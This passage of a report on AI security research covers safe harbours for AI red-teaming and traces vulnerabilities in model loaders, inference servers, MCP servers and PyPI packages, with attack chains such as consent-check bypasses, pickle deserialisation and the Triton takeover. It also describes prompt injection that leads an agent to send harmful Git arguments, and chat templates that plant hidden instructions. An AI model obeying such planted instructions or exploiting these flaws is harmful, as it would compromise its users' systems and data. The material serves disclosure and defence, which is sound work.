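The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* proposes renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Supporters of new or expanded exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

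### Promises from companies

Where the law does not protect researchers, a company can publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow its rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* sets out two standard versions that companies on the platform can adopt, one for security research and one for AI research. HackerOne (2026) introduced the AI version in January 2026. IBM (2025), GitHub and Anthropic have written their own policies.

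| Policy | What it offers or requires | Bias or harmful output? |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, security version | No legal action over good-faith security research | No |
| HackerOne, AI version | No legal action, limited exemptions from terms of service, and support if a third party makes a claim | Yes, through its cover for model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses |
| IBM | Support for good-faith research into security flaws | No |
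| GitHub | No legal action over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy, and a limited exemption from site rules | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Freedom to publish vulnerabilities, with the timing agreed first | No |

New programmes on HackerOne get the security version by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Neither version changes which systems are in scope, and the AI version applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the company in the example adopted the AI version, researchers could test the assistant for harmful answers without fear of the company suing them, but the hosting provider would have made no such promise.

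GitHub's policy partly deals with that problem. Before GitHub passes details of a report to an affected third party, it tells the researcher and gets the third party to promise not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

Joining a bounty platform does not guarantee this kind of protection. Huntr's *Participation Terms* contain no safe harbour. Researchers must obey all relevant laws and cover Palo Alto Networks' costs if their work breaks a law or infringes someone's rights. They also hand over the intellectual property in their reports and agree not to disclose the reports to third parties. Researchers who care more about publishing a finding than about the bounty should read these terms before submitting it.

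### The case for protecting AI evaluators

A promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher who loses access to the model. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore called for both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account bans. The technical safe harbour would address the problem that Perlmutter said copyright law could not fix.

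Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors expanded the argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). As Longpre and Appel summarise it, outsiders find problems that a developer's own staff miss, but many don't report them because they lack legal protection and don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer. Different AI systems often share the same flaw, so failing to tell every affected developer can leave several companies' users at risk. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to measure how much research the threat of a lawsuit or ban prevents, because projects that never start leave little record.

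The paper calls on developers to publish rules of engagement and not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules. It also recommends extending bounties, which often cover only security flaws, to flaws in safety and trustworthiness. A standard reporting form would help the findings reach everyone affected.

Developers have reason to worry that criminals would pose as researchers, because someone who wants a model's help with an attack may send exactly the same messages as someone testing whether it will refuse. The Department of Justice made a similar point about ordinary hacking when it announced its policy, saying that claiming to do research was not a "free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

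Developers have dealt with this risk by vetting users before giving them access to their most capable hacking tools. *Policy Pulse* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August 2026 to approved users only, completed 95% of advanced cyber security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model with its safeguards. Google has a similar programme. Vetting makes it harder for anonymous criminals to get access, but *Policy Pulse* objected in September that it also shuts out independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, and that neither company had published its approval criteria.

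Supporters of safe harbours would rely more on rules about conduct. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* would protect only public-interest research that follows established disclosure practice. It would not let the company judge good faith at its "sole discretion", as it said Meta and Anthropic did in 2024. HackerOne wants the company and the researcher to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and to judge it by accepted best practice if they can't. It says a company should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

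Rules for security testing are fairer when they judge researchers by their conduct rather than by the results of their tests. A law that Latvia proposed in July 2026 would let researchers probe important systems only if the testing did not endanger those systems. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that a careful researcher could lose the law's protection because a fragile system happened to crash.

These conditions work better for lawsuits than for account bans. A company can look at the whole test and the researcher's report before deciding whether to sue, but it may have only a few alarming messages when deciding whether to suspend an account. It could therefore reasonably ask researchers to register beforehand.

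Harmful output is harder to handle safely than a software vulnerability. A tester can prove that a server is vulnerable by running a harmless command, but a tester who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon then has the instructions. The scope for such tests could require researchers to stop once the model begins to comply, or to test with a harmless topic that the developer has told the model to refuse.

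## Finding flaws in model files and the code that loads them

A program that uses a trained model needs the model's weights and a description of how they fit together. Some file formats store that description as instructions that the computer carries out when someone opens the file, so an attacker who writes the instructions can run code on the machine of anyone who loads the model. Newer formats leave the instructions out, but researchers still find vulnerabilities in the software that loads these files, usually because it acts on other information that came with the weights.

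### Why opening a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a short program, written in pickle's own simple language, that rebuilds an object such as a trained model step by step. One step might create a list and another might fill it with numbers. A step can also import a function from the user's machine and call it with arguments from the file, which lets pickle rebuild almost any kind of object. But that function could delete files or start other programs, and it runs while the file is loading, before the user has used the model.

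Python's developers warn in its documentation that pickle "is not secure" and that people should load only data they trust. Because this danger is already documented, researchers look instead for loaders that run code even though their developers promised they wouldn't.

### Safer formats and what they give up

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, still saves models with pickle, but since version 2.6 it has loaded them through a restricted reader by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that this weights-only mode allows only some simple types of data and the functions needed to rebuild tensors (the grids of numbers that hold the weights). If a file tries to import anything else, loading stops with an error. The error message includes instructions for turning the restriction off and a warning to do so only for files from a trusted source.

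Other formats store no program. A safetensors file holds the weights and one block of metadata in JSON, a common text format for labelled values. ONNX stores the weights with a graph of the model's calculations, built from a limited set of predefined operations. Keras, another neural network library, uses a ZIP archive in which a JSON file describes each layer, and the loader builds the layers from that description.

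*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies formats by whether they store code or data and whether the file alone is enough to rebuild the model. The table follows this classification and adds safetensors.

| Format or setting | Code or data? | Can the file alone rebuild the model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted pickle | Code | Yes, unless the model uses custom classes | A file can run anything on loading |
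| PyTorch, weights-only | Code, with few permitted functions | No | The user must get the model's design elsewhere |
| safetensors | Data | No | The same |
| ONNX | Data | Yes, for running the model | Supports fewer models and is poorly suited to further training |
| Keras archive | Data | Usually | The loader turns descriptions into working code |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data | Yes | The stored calculations can themselves do harm |
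| XGBoost JSON | Data | Yes, apart from some training settings | Works only for XGBoost's own kind of model |

Users want to load any model with a single command. This requires a loader that can build whatever the file describes, including what an attacker has put there. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how much a format can express, even if it stores only data. A JSON file contains no program, but if the loader reads a function's name from the file and calls that function, the effect is much like loading a pickle file. Four of the six vulnerabilities they found in Keras and Skops, a format for another machine learning library, arose in roughly this way.

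XGBoost mostly avoids the trade-off because all its models share a structure that the library already defines. Designers of neural networks keep inventing new structures, so a fixed list of parts soon goes out of date.

### The consent setting for remote code

When existing libraries don't support a new model design, its developers usually publish Python code alongside the weights so that users don't have to write it themselves from a description. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They identified it partly by file names, so some of those models may work without it. The percentage is small, but the repositories include that of DeepSeek-R1, a very popular language model.

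Two of Hugging Face's main libraries, transformers and diffusers, use the "trust_remote_code" setting to control whether custom code from a model's repository can run. The setting is off by default. If a model needs custom code, the library should stop and tell the user to inspect the code before turning the setting on. Once the setting is on, the code can do anything on the machine that the user can do.

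Many companies forbid staff to turn this setting on and treat everything else as safe. Researchers can test the assumption behind this policy, that nothing from the repository will run while the setting is off.

### How researchers search a loader

A large library contains far more code than it uses to load a model, so it helps to start with the files that loading opens and follow every function call from there. Siddiq and colleagues did this automatically for the custom code in their study and narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading.

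The researcher then traces what the program does with each value that comes from the repository. For example, Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* examines how transformers reads a model's configuration file and finds that the library copied every field into its internal settings, including fields meant only for its own use. The paper lists those private fields and follows each one through the code.

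One field in a model's configuration file chose the software that transformers used to compute attention, the calculation that relates the words in a text to one another. The field could be set to a package on Hugging Face, which transformers would then download and run. Loading an untrusted configuration file could therefore run untrusted code, even with "trust_remote_code" off. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-4372, affected people who had also installed the optional kernels package.

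The library's developers knew the field was sensitive. Their code removed it when saving a configuration but not when reading one, even though only a file being read could come from a stranger. Version 5.3.0 blocks that field and a similar one, and requires consent for packages from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones covers only the dangers developers have already thought of.

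Tracing can also reveal that the attacker controls the protection itself. The Transformers loader for LightGlue, an image-matching model, had this vulnerability. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-5241*, the loader took the value of "trust_remote_code" from the model's own configuration file and used it for a later step, overriding the user's refusal. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5241* lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected.

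The researcher also needs to confirm that each check runs before the action it is supposed to prevent, and that both use the same copy of the file. If the file can change in between, the check may approve one version and the program may run another. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Old file formats are worth testing separately, because developers often add strict checks for a new format but keep the old loading routine so that people can still open their existing models. Digregorio and colleagues found that both Keras and Skops passed some older files to routines without the newer protections, and did not warn the user.

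### Metadata that ran as code

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found vulnerabilities in three libraries by examining how they handled metadata. The libraries were Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Each saved complicated settings along with a model and used Hydra, a library Meta maintains, to turn those settings back into Python objects.

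Hydra's function for this takes a name and some arguments, then calls whatever has that name with those arguments. The three libraries used it to build their own components, so a setting might name a type of layer and give its size. But Hydra also accepts the names of functions unrelated to models. An attacker could replace the layer's name with that of a function that runs commands, and the library would call it while loading the model.

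| Library | Where the settings were | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | A settings file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 checks each name and what it refers to |
| Uni2TS | A configuration file next to the weights | A list of permitted modules, added on 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | A configuration file, or the metadata inside the safetensors file | A list of permitted classes, added in June 2025 |

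Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors, so even users who had chosen the format for its safety were at risk. The format worked as intended. It stored text, which FlexTok's code then treated as instructions.

Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden functions. An attacker could get around the list because Python can often reach the same function under several names. The developers warn users in the documentation not to rely on it. Nvidia's fix for NeMo is stronger. NeMo first checks that each name begins with the name of an approved package. It then imports whatever the name refers to and checks what it is and where it really comes from, which catches a dangerous function under a harmless-looking name. It repeats these checks for nested settings.

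Palo Alto Networks told the suppliers about the vulnerabilities in April 2025. Nvidia and Salesforce each assigned a CVE ID (CVE-2025-23304 and CVE-2026-22584) and rated the severity as high. The vulnerability in NeMo had existed since at least 2020, and by January 2026 more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used any of the three vulnerabilities.

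There may be more vulnerabilities to find. In October 2025 the company counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra isn't a vulnerability in itself, because the settings may come from the user or the library's own code, so a researcher would need to check whether any of them pass it settings from a downloaded model.

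### The diffusers check that ran too early

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has about seven million downloads a month. It assembles each model's components into a pipeline, and some repositories supply their own pipeline code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes several ways to make diffusers run that code without the user's consent. Zaban and Shani, who work for the security company Zafran, published their account in July 2026, after Hugging Face had fixed the problem.

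Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository. It then read the configuration again from the downloaded copy, worked out which code to use, and ran it without a second check. An attacker therefore had to make the loading step find code that the download step had missed.

CVE-2026-44827 arose because the download and loading steps handled a missing value differently. If the user hadn't named a custom pipeline, the loading step converted the missing name to text and looked for a file with that name. The download step did not look for such a file. An attacker who added one to a repository could run code without changing the configuration, and the model could still work normally, so the user might not notice.

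CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and by default each request took the newest version available. An attacker could let a harmless configuration pass the check, then replace it with one that specified custom code before the second request. The gap between the requests was only about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so it would be very hard to target a particular person. But the owner of a popular repository could make and undo the change repeatedly and reach a small share of the people downloading it. People who already had all the files on their machines were safe unless they downloaded them again.

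CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that the GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, the user loads a model from one repository with pipeline code from another, and diffusers checked only the model's repository. In the other two, the model is in a local folder, so diffusers skipped the download step and the check inside it. It could then run pipeline code from the hub or a custom component from the folder.

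Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* traces all three variants to a check that ran in the download step rather than at the point where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the loading point, so it should still run if someone finds a new route to the code. This is a better fix than separately blocking each trick the researchers found.

Zafran reported the two vulnerabilities on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the fixed version six weeks later, on 30 April. (Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May.) Zaban and Shani date the public CVE record for the timing flaw to 20 May, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 15 July. Either way, users who relied on CVE records to decide when to upgrade would have been exposed for weeks after the fix was available.

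Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in transformers that affects users who turn on "trust_remote_code". After a user inspects and approves a repository's code, transformers in some cases downloads a newer version of the code file, prints a warning, and runs the new code anyway. Users can protect themselves by pinning the repository, which means requesting an exact version instead of the newest.

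### A file saved before the user could refuse

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 2026) described a consent check that ran too late. Transformers lets a repository supply its own Python routine for generating text. When a user loaded such a routine, the library downloaded the file and saved it in a cache (a folder of files kept for reuse) before checking for consent. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed on the disk.

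Comparing similar functions makes this kind of mistake easier to spot. In transformers, the functions that load models, tokenisers and configurations all checked for consent before fetching any code, but the function for custom text generation did not.

CVE-2026-80047 is less direct than the diffusers vulnerabilities because the attacker's file does not run immediately. CERT/CC warned that transformers might later take the file from the cache while loading a model the user trusts. That would require the same cache path to come up again, and the notice does not describe anyone making this happen. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) still gives it a high severity score of 7.8. A company with many jobs sharing one cache has more reason to worry than someone trying a single model on a laptop.

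CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August and published the notice on 1 September, without a fix or a statement from the company. The notice first listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. CERT/CC later corrected the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and added that version 5.17.0 fixes the problem. Someone running version 5.10 who read only the original notice would have wrongly concluded they were safe. The original also advised users to inspect or clear the cache, which is still worth doing after an upgrade because files from earlier attempts may remain there.

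Hugging Face's *Require trust_remote_code to run a local-directory custom_generate*, a note on a code change, describes another gap in the same feature. Transformers trusted any local folder and ran its text-generation routine without the user's consent, even though the folder may hold a model from a stranger. Vancir's reports on diffusers involved the same assumption that local folders are safe, which suggests that researchers should test local copies whenever they test downloads.

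### What a safe format does not cover

A format that stores only weights doesn't protect users from the code they need to run the model, and people may overlook this. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and asked how comfortable they would be loading one in PyTorch. Average comfort rose from 5.9 out of 10 for unrestricted loading to 7.0 for weights-only loading, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 28 to 13. Yet respondents were told that weights-only loading would require them to get the model's definition separately, perhaps from code that somebody else had shared. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so it gives only a rough idea of what practitioners believe.

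Someone who downloads safetensors weights may still end up opening a pickle file if they approve the separate code that comes with them. Siddiq and colleagues searched the custom code on Hugging Face with Semgrep, a tool that looks for risky patterns, and it flagged 1,691 repositories. The most common weakness was unsafe deserialisation. A Semgrep match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

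The parser, which reads a file's structure, can also contain mistakes. If it doesn't check sizes and types carefully, a malformed file may overwrite memory it shouldn't reach, and an attacker can sometimes use this to run code. PyTorch's weights-only reader had such a vulnerability, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that version 2.10.0 fixed it. Pluto Security notes that an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, let a crafted file run code in weights-only mode in 2025.

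PyTorch's developers do not claim that the mode stops every attack. A file can still crash the program or use up its memory, and a file that loads normally can contain values that cause a memory error later, in the user's own code. Researchers often search for parser bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many damaged files and watching for crashes.

Because a loader's protections can fail, Pluto Security recommends that companies isolate model loading in their everyday systems, much as careful testers do. This would reduce the harm from most of the types of vulnerability above, including vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

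Isolation protects much less against a malicious chat template. The template arranges the customer's question, the earlier conversation and any fixed instructions into the text that the model reads. It is written in a small programming language and usually comes in a text file beside the weights. A template can run code if the program that fills it in doesn't limit what the language can do, and isolation would help with that. But a template can also add a hidden instruction to every conversation using only its normal features. The weights would be identical to the original developer's, and a scan for dangerous functions would find nothing. A tester can catch this by printing the complete text that reaches the model and comparing it with what the original developer's template produces.

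## Finding flaws in training, serving and agent software

A harmless model can still run on a vulnerable server. Companies use software to train their models, serve their answers and connect them to other systems. Most vulnerabilities researchers report in this software are ordinary ones, such as a missing login or a file name that leads outside the intended folder.

The table lists the main kinds of software and the mistakes a researcher might look for first in each.

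| Software | What it does | What an attacker could gain | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings, results and files of each training run | Models and training data | Path traversal through the names of stored files |
| Notebook server | Lets people write and run code in a browser | The ability to run code, which is the tool's purpose | Missing login |
| Pipeline tool | Schedules training jobs across many machines | Control of those machines, and the passwords they hold | Missing login; command injection through job settings |
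| Inference server | Answers requests using a model | The model and its users' questions | Unsafe deserialisation between machines; requests that corrupt memory |
| Vector database | Stores documents so that a model can search them by meaning | Private documents | Missing checks on who can read what |
| Agent framework | Lets a model choose and carry out a series of actions | Anything the agent can reach | Running code that the model wrote |
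| MCP server | Connects agents to a tool, such as a database | The files and accounts behind the tool | Command injection; path traversal |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Suppliers don't always accept that a missing login is a vulnerability. The developers of Ray, a system for spreading work across many machines, have disputed this, for example.

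### Old mistakes in new tools

Path traversal and poor access control, the most common problems in Huntr's bounty reports on AI software, are old mistakes. Other vulnerabilities from 2024 were also of familiar kinds. Open WebUI, a chat interface for models, mishandled file paths in ordinary requests, and the LiteLLM gateway let callers choose where the server sent its own requests.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) searched three public databases and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source AI components that Huntr listed as targets. Five security researchers reviewed the reports and found that only 41 of the vulnerabilities (1.4%) needed a language model to do something as part of the attack. The researchers left out unclear cases, so the true number may be slightly higher.

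Those 41 were unusually serious, and just over half were rated critical. In 20 of them, the program ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. For example, an attacker could get an agent built with the Langroid framework to put a malicious expression into its plan for a database query. Langroid then evaluated the expression, which could give the attacker control of the machine.

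MCP software shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched public vulnerability records up to February 2026 and found 24 that concerned the protocol rather than unrelated technologies with the same initials. Command injection accounted for seven, path traversal for five and other ways of running code for four. In 18 of the 24, the software had not properly checked its input. The sample is too small to show how common each mistake is across all MCP software.

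Two vulnerabilities in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, show how an agent can make an old mistake easier to exploit. Before version 2025.12.17, the server passed some arguments to Git without checking them properly. It also did not confirm that a requested repository was the one the user had allowed. An attacker could hide instructions in text that the agent would read, without contacting the server directly, and the agent might then send the harmful arguments to the server.

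This kind of chain is fairly common. Shifat and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 of their GitHub advisories by the type of AI risk involved, and 37 fell into more than one category. Seven combined a manipulated prompt, a program that used the model's output without checking it, and an agent with too much power to act on that output. The advisories' standard fields recorded only the coding mistake. A maintainer who relied on those fields could fix the mistake without realising that the agent also had more access than it needed.

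### Why these mistakes are common

Much of this software began as research tools. Someone writing a tool for their own laboratory can assume that everyone on the network is a colleague, so they may see a login as a nuisance and leave it out. They may also use pickle because it is a convenient way to send Python objects between machines. These choices become dangerous when a company puts the same tool on a public cloud.

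Users can remove the remaining protection with a single setting. Nguyen and colleagues cite a developer who warned that people had exposed more than 1,000 installations of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, to the internet by copying a start-up option that makes the program accept connections from any address.

Releasing software quickly adds to the problem. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, observes that open-source AI projects compete on performance and often borrow code from one another to keep up. A study by He and colleagues found that MCP developers had put off security to make their products easier to set up, and that the protocol's first specification left some protections undefined. These explanations fit the vulnerabilities, but neither source compared AI projects with slower-moving projects.

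### How to search a server

A search usually starts with a list of every way to send data to the program. Triton, Nvidia's open-source inference server, accepts web requests to run models, load or unload them, change logging settings and register areas of memory, among other things. Documentation may leave out connections meant only for other parts of the same system, so the researcher should also run the program and see which network ports it opens.

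A program that accepts connections only from its own machine still belongs on the list. A vulnerability described by He and colleagues, in a widely used kit for building MCP software, let a malicious web page reach a server on the visitor's computer. The restriction didn't prevent this because the visitor's browser was running on the same machine as the server.

The researcher then reads the default settings, because many users never change them. The important ones control whether the program requires a login, which addresses it accepts connections from and which optional features are on. Triton's login checks are optional for most kinds of request and off by default, so anyone who can reach the server may be able to exploit a flaw in how it handles those requests.

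The next step is to trace what the program does with data from each interface. Researchers can also work backwards from a risky line of code, as a new employee did in Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025). The scanning tool Semgrep had flagged places where Triton reserved memory according to how many pieces a request was stored in. Requests are usually stored in one piece, so the warning seemed to matter little in practice.

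But web standards let a client send a request in any number of small chunks. The employee realized that thousands of tiny chunks could make Triton reserve more memory than that part of the program had available. A 3 MB request could crash a server with the default settings. The scanner had found the suspicious code, but a person who understood web requests had to work out how an attacker could use it.

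Testing should happen on an isolated copy. The Trail of Bits employee built a version of Triton with extra debugging information and wrote a program that recorded each crash and restarted the server. The employee did not find a way to run code. Nvidia still scored the two resulting vulnerabilities 9.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker could do much more than crash the server. This assumption is cautious but reasonable for errors that corrupt memory. At least one of the vulnerabilities had been in Triton for more than five years.

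Agents are harder to test because a model may respond differently each time. Ma and colleagues avoided this variation by recording harmful model outputs and replaying them to the program. This tests whether the program handles these outputs safely, but not how often an attacker could get the model to produce them.

After confirming a vulnerability, a researcher's last step is to look for the same code in other projects. They can search for the unsafe function, distinctive lines near it and comments that credit another project. Each match needs its own test, because one project may use the function only for trusted data while another exposes it to the network.

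### ShadowMQ and the copied code

In 2024 Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its models. Llama Stack passed messages between programs using ZeroMQ, a library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object with pickle. Llama Stack used this function on a network connection with no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran code.

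Oligo then searched other inference software and found nearly identical code in several projects. It called the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

| Project | CVE ID | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default | May 2025 |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that each message comes from someone with a secret key | May 2025 |
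| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed by Oligo | Incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable at publication |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed by Oligo | No fix | Still vulnerable at publication |

The fixes do not all give the same protection. A data-only format removes pickle's ability to run code while loading data. Nvidia's check blocks anyone without the key, but if the software still uses pickle behind it, anyone who steals the key could run code.

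The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) traced the whole pattern to the vulnerability in Meta's software, but Oligo's account does not show that vLLM or Nvidia copied from Meta. Developers at vLLM and Nvidia may have chosen the same function because it was convenient, and Oligo says documentation rarely warned about it. A search for copied files alone would miss projects that made the mistake independently, so researchers should also search for the function.

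Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle, so this count doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable. The Hacker News gave two severity scores for Meta's vulnerability, 6.3 and 9.3, so a user could reasonably have treated it as either medium or critical.

SGLang continued to have the same problem. In March 2026 Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported two more places where SGLang used pickle on messages from untrusted senders. One was in its software for generating images and other media, and the other was in a feature that splits a model's work between machines. Both could be exploited only if the user had exposed those features to the network. CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as the fix. CERT/CC has also described another open ZeroMQ connection in SGLang, in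 a backup system for very large models. After a project fixes one copy of a mistake, a researcher should therefore search the rest of that project for others.

### How three Triton weaknesses led to a takeover

On 15 May 2025 the cloud security company Wiz told Nvidia about three vulnerabilities in Triton. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an attacker with no account could combine them to take over the server.

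Triton can run models from many libraries. It passes each request to a backend, a component that runs a particular kind of model. Wiz studied the Python backend, which some other backends also use. One of its two parts receives the request, and the other runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, an area of the computer's memory that more than one program can use. Each area has a name, and a program that has the name may be able to open the area.

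The attack began with an unusually large request, which could make Triton's Python backend run out of shared memory. Triton then returned an error message that included the full name of the backend's private memory area. An attacker would have had little chance of guessing this name, because it contained a long random identifier.

The attacker could then misuse Triton's shared memory feature, which lets a client on the same machine put its data in a shared memory region and pass Triton the region's name instead of sending large amounts of data over the network. Triton did not check whether the named region belonged to the client or to one of Triton's own components, so an attacker could register the backend's private region and then read from it and write to it with ordinary requests.

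That area held customers' data, the messages that the two parts of the backend used to control each other, and pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something. An attacker who changed the messages or pointers could make the backend act on a false message, or read or write in the wrong place. Wiz concluded that this could let the attacker run code. It described the possible routes but withheld the details of the final step.

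According to SecurityWeek, two of the vulnerabilities were rated high severity and one medium. They were more serious together because each removed a protection that would have limited the others. Leaking the name would have done little harm if Triton had refused to register its own private memory. The missing check would have been hard to exploit if the name had stayed secret, and the unprotected control messages would have mattered less if outsiders could not write to them.

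A triage team that looked at each report separately might have dismissed the error message as a minor leak. A researcher who finds such a leak should check what else in the program accepts the leaked information. In this case, Triton's interface for registering shared memory did, and it appeared in the list of Triton's interfaces.

Other research makes the final step more plausible. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a separate flaw in how Triton handled the same kind of internal message. An attacker could combine this flaw with other vulnerabilities to run code with full control of the system.

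A successful attacker could steal the models, read users' questions, change the answers or move on to other machines on the network. Nvidia acknowledged Wiz's report the next day and released a fix on 4 August, 81 days after the report. Wiz published its account the same day, so users had to upgrade quickly.

### Packages that attackers altered

Careful testing of a program's source code can miss an attack on the package that people install. In December 2024, an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics by exploiting automated scripts that the project used on GitHub to process outsiders' proposed changes. One script treated part of a proposal's name as a command, so the attacker could run code by choosing a suitable name.

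Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) records that the researcher Adnan Khan had reported this weakness in August. The maintainers fixed it the same day, then reintroduced it ten days later.

The attacker first tampered with stored files that the project used to build its releases, so the normal release process published the miner. PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, keeps signed records of how some releases were built. Its *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that these records showed the first two bad versions had come through the project's usual process. Two later versions had no such records because the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token that the project had never revoked.

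In the best-documented case of 2026, an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM on 24 March that stole passwords, access keys and other secrets. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, an already compromised security scanner they used in their release process.

| Bad version | How it reached PyPI | Early sign of trouble | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Normal release process | A user reported that Google had blocked their account for mining, about 3 hours after release | 12 hours 24 minutes |
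| Ultralytics 8.3.42 | Normal release process | Users were already investigating the previous version | 1 hour |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | Direct upload with an old token | Khan publicly warned about it after 2 hours 18 minutes | 8 hours 27 minutes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.46 | Direct upload with an old token | Khan's warning covered this version too | 7 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Direct upload with stolen credentials | A user's machine crashed; the first report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |

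The LiteLLM figures come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says those versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry, and it received the first report after those 40 minutes had passed. LiteLLM sensibly told everyone who installed or upgraded the package over a period of more than five hours to check their machines.

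People noticed both attacks largely because the malware strained the machines it ran on. The Ultralytics miner used so much computing power that users complained. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor automatically installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A bug in the malware then made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

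Comparing the published package with the project's source code is a more dependable check. In the Ultralytics case, a user reported a mismatch between the two about nine hours after the first bad release. FutureSearch found that LiteLLM 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. Researchers can also examine a project's release scripts before an attack. PyPI recommends zizmor, a free tool that looks for unsafe scripts like the one in Ultralytics.

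The same kind of attack later compromised the Python package of the AI company Mistral. Microsoft found that version 2.4.6 downloaded and ran a malicious file whenever someone used the package on Linux, Tom's Hardware reported. The attacker had named the file after Hugging Face's Transformers library, perhaps so it would look normal on a machine used for AI work.

Users can reduce the risk by installing only exact versions they have already checked. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. The official LiteLLM container image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, was safe because it used fixed versions. PyPI also suggests waiting about three days before installing new releases, except for security fixes. This delay would have avoided every bad version in the table. But if everyone waited, fewer users would notice a crash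 or a busy processor, so the delay works best if researchers scan new releases in the meantime.

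## Searching model hubs for malicious uploads

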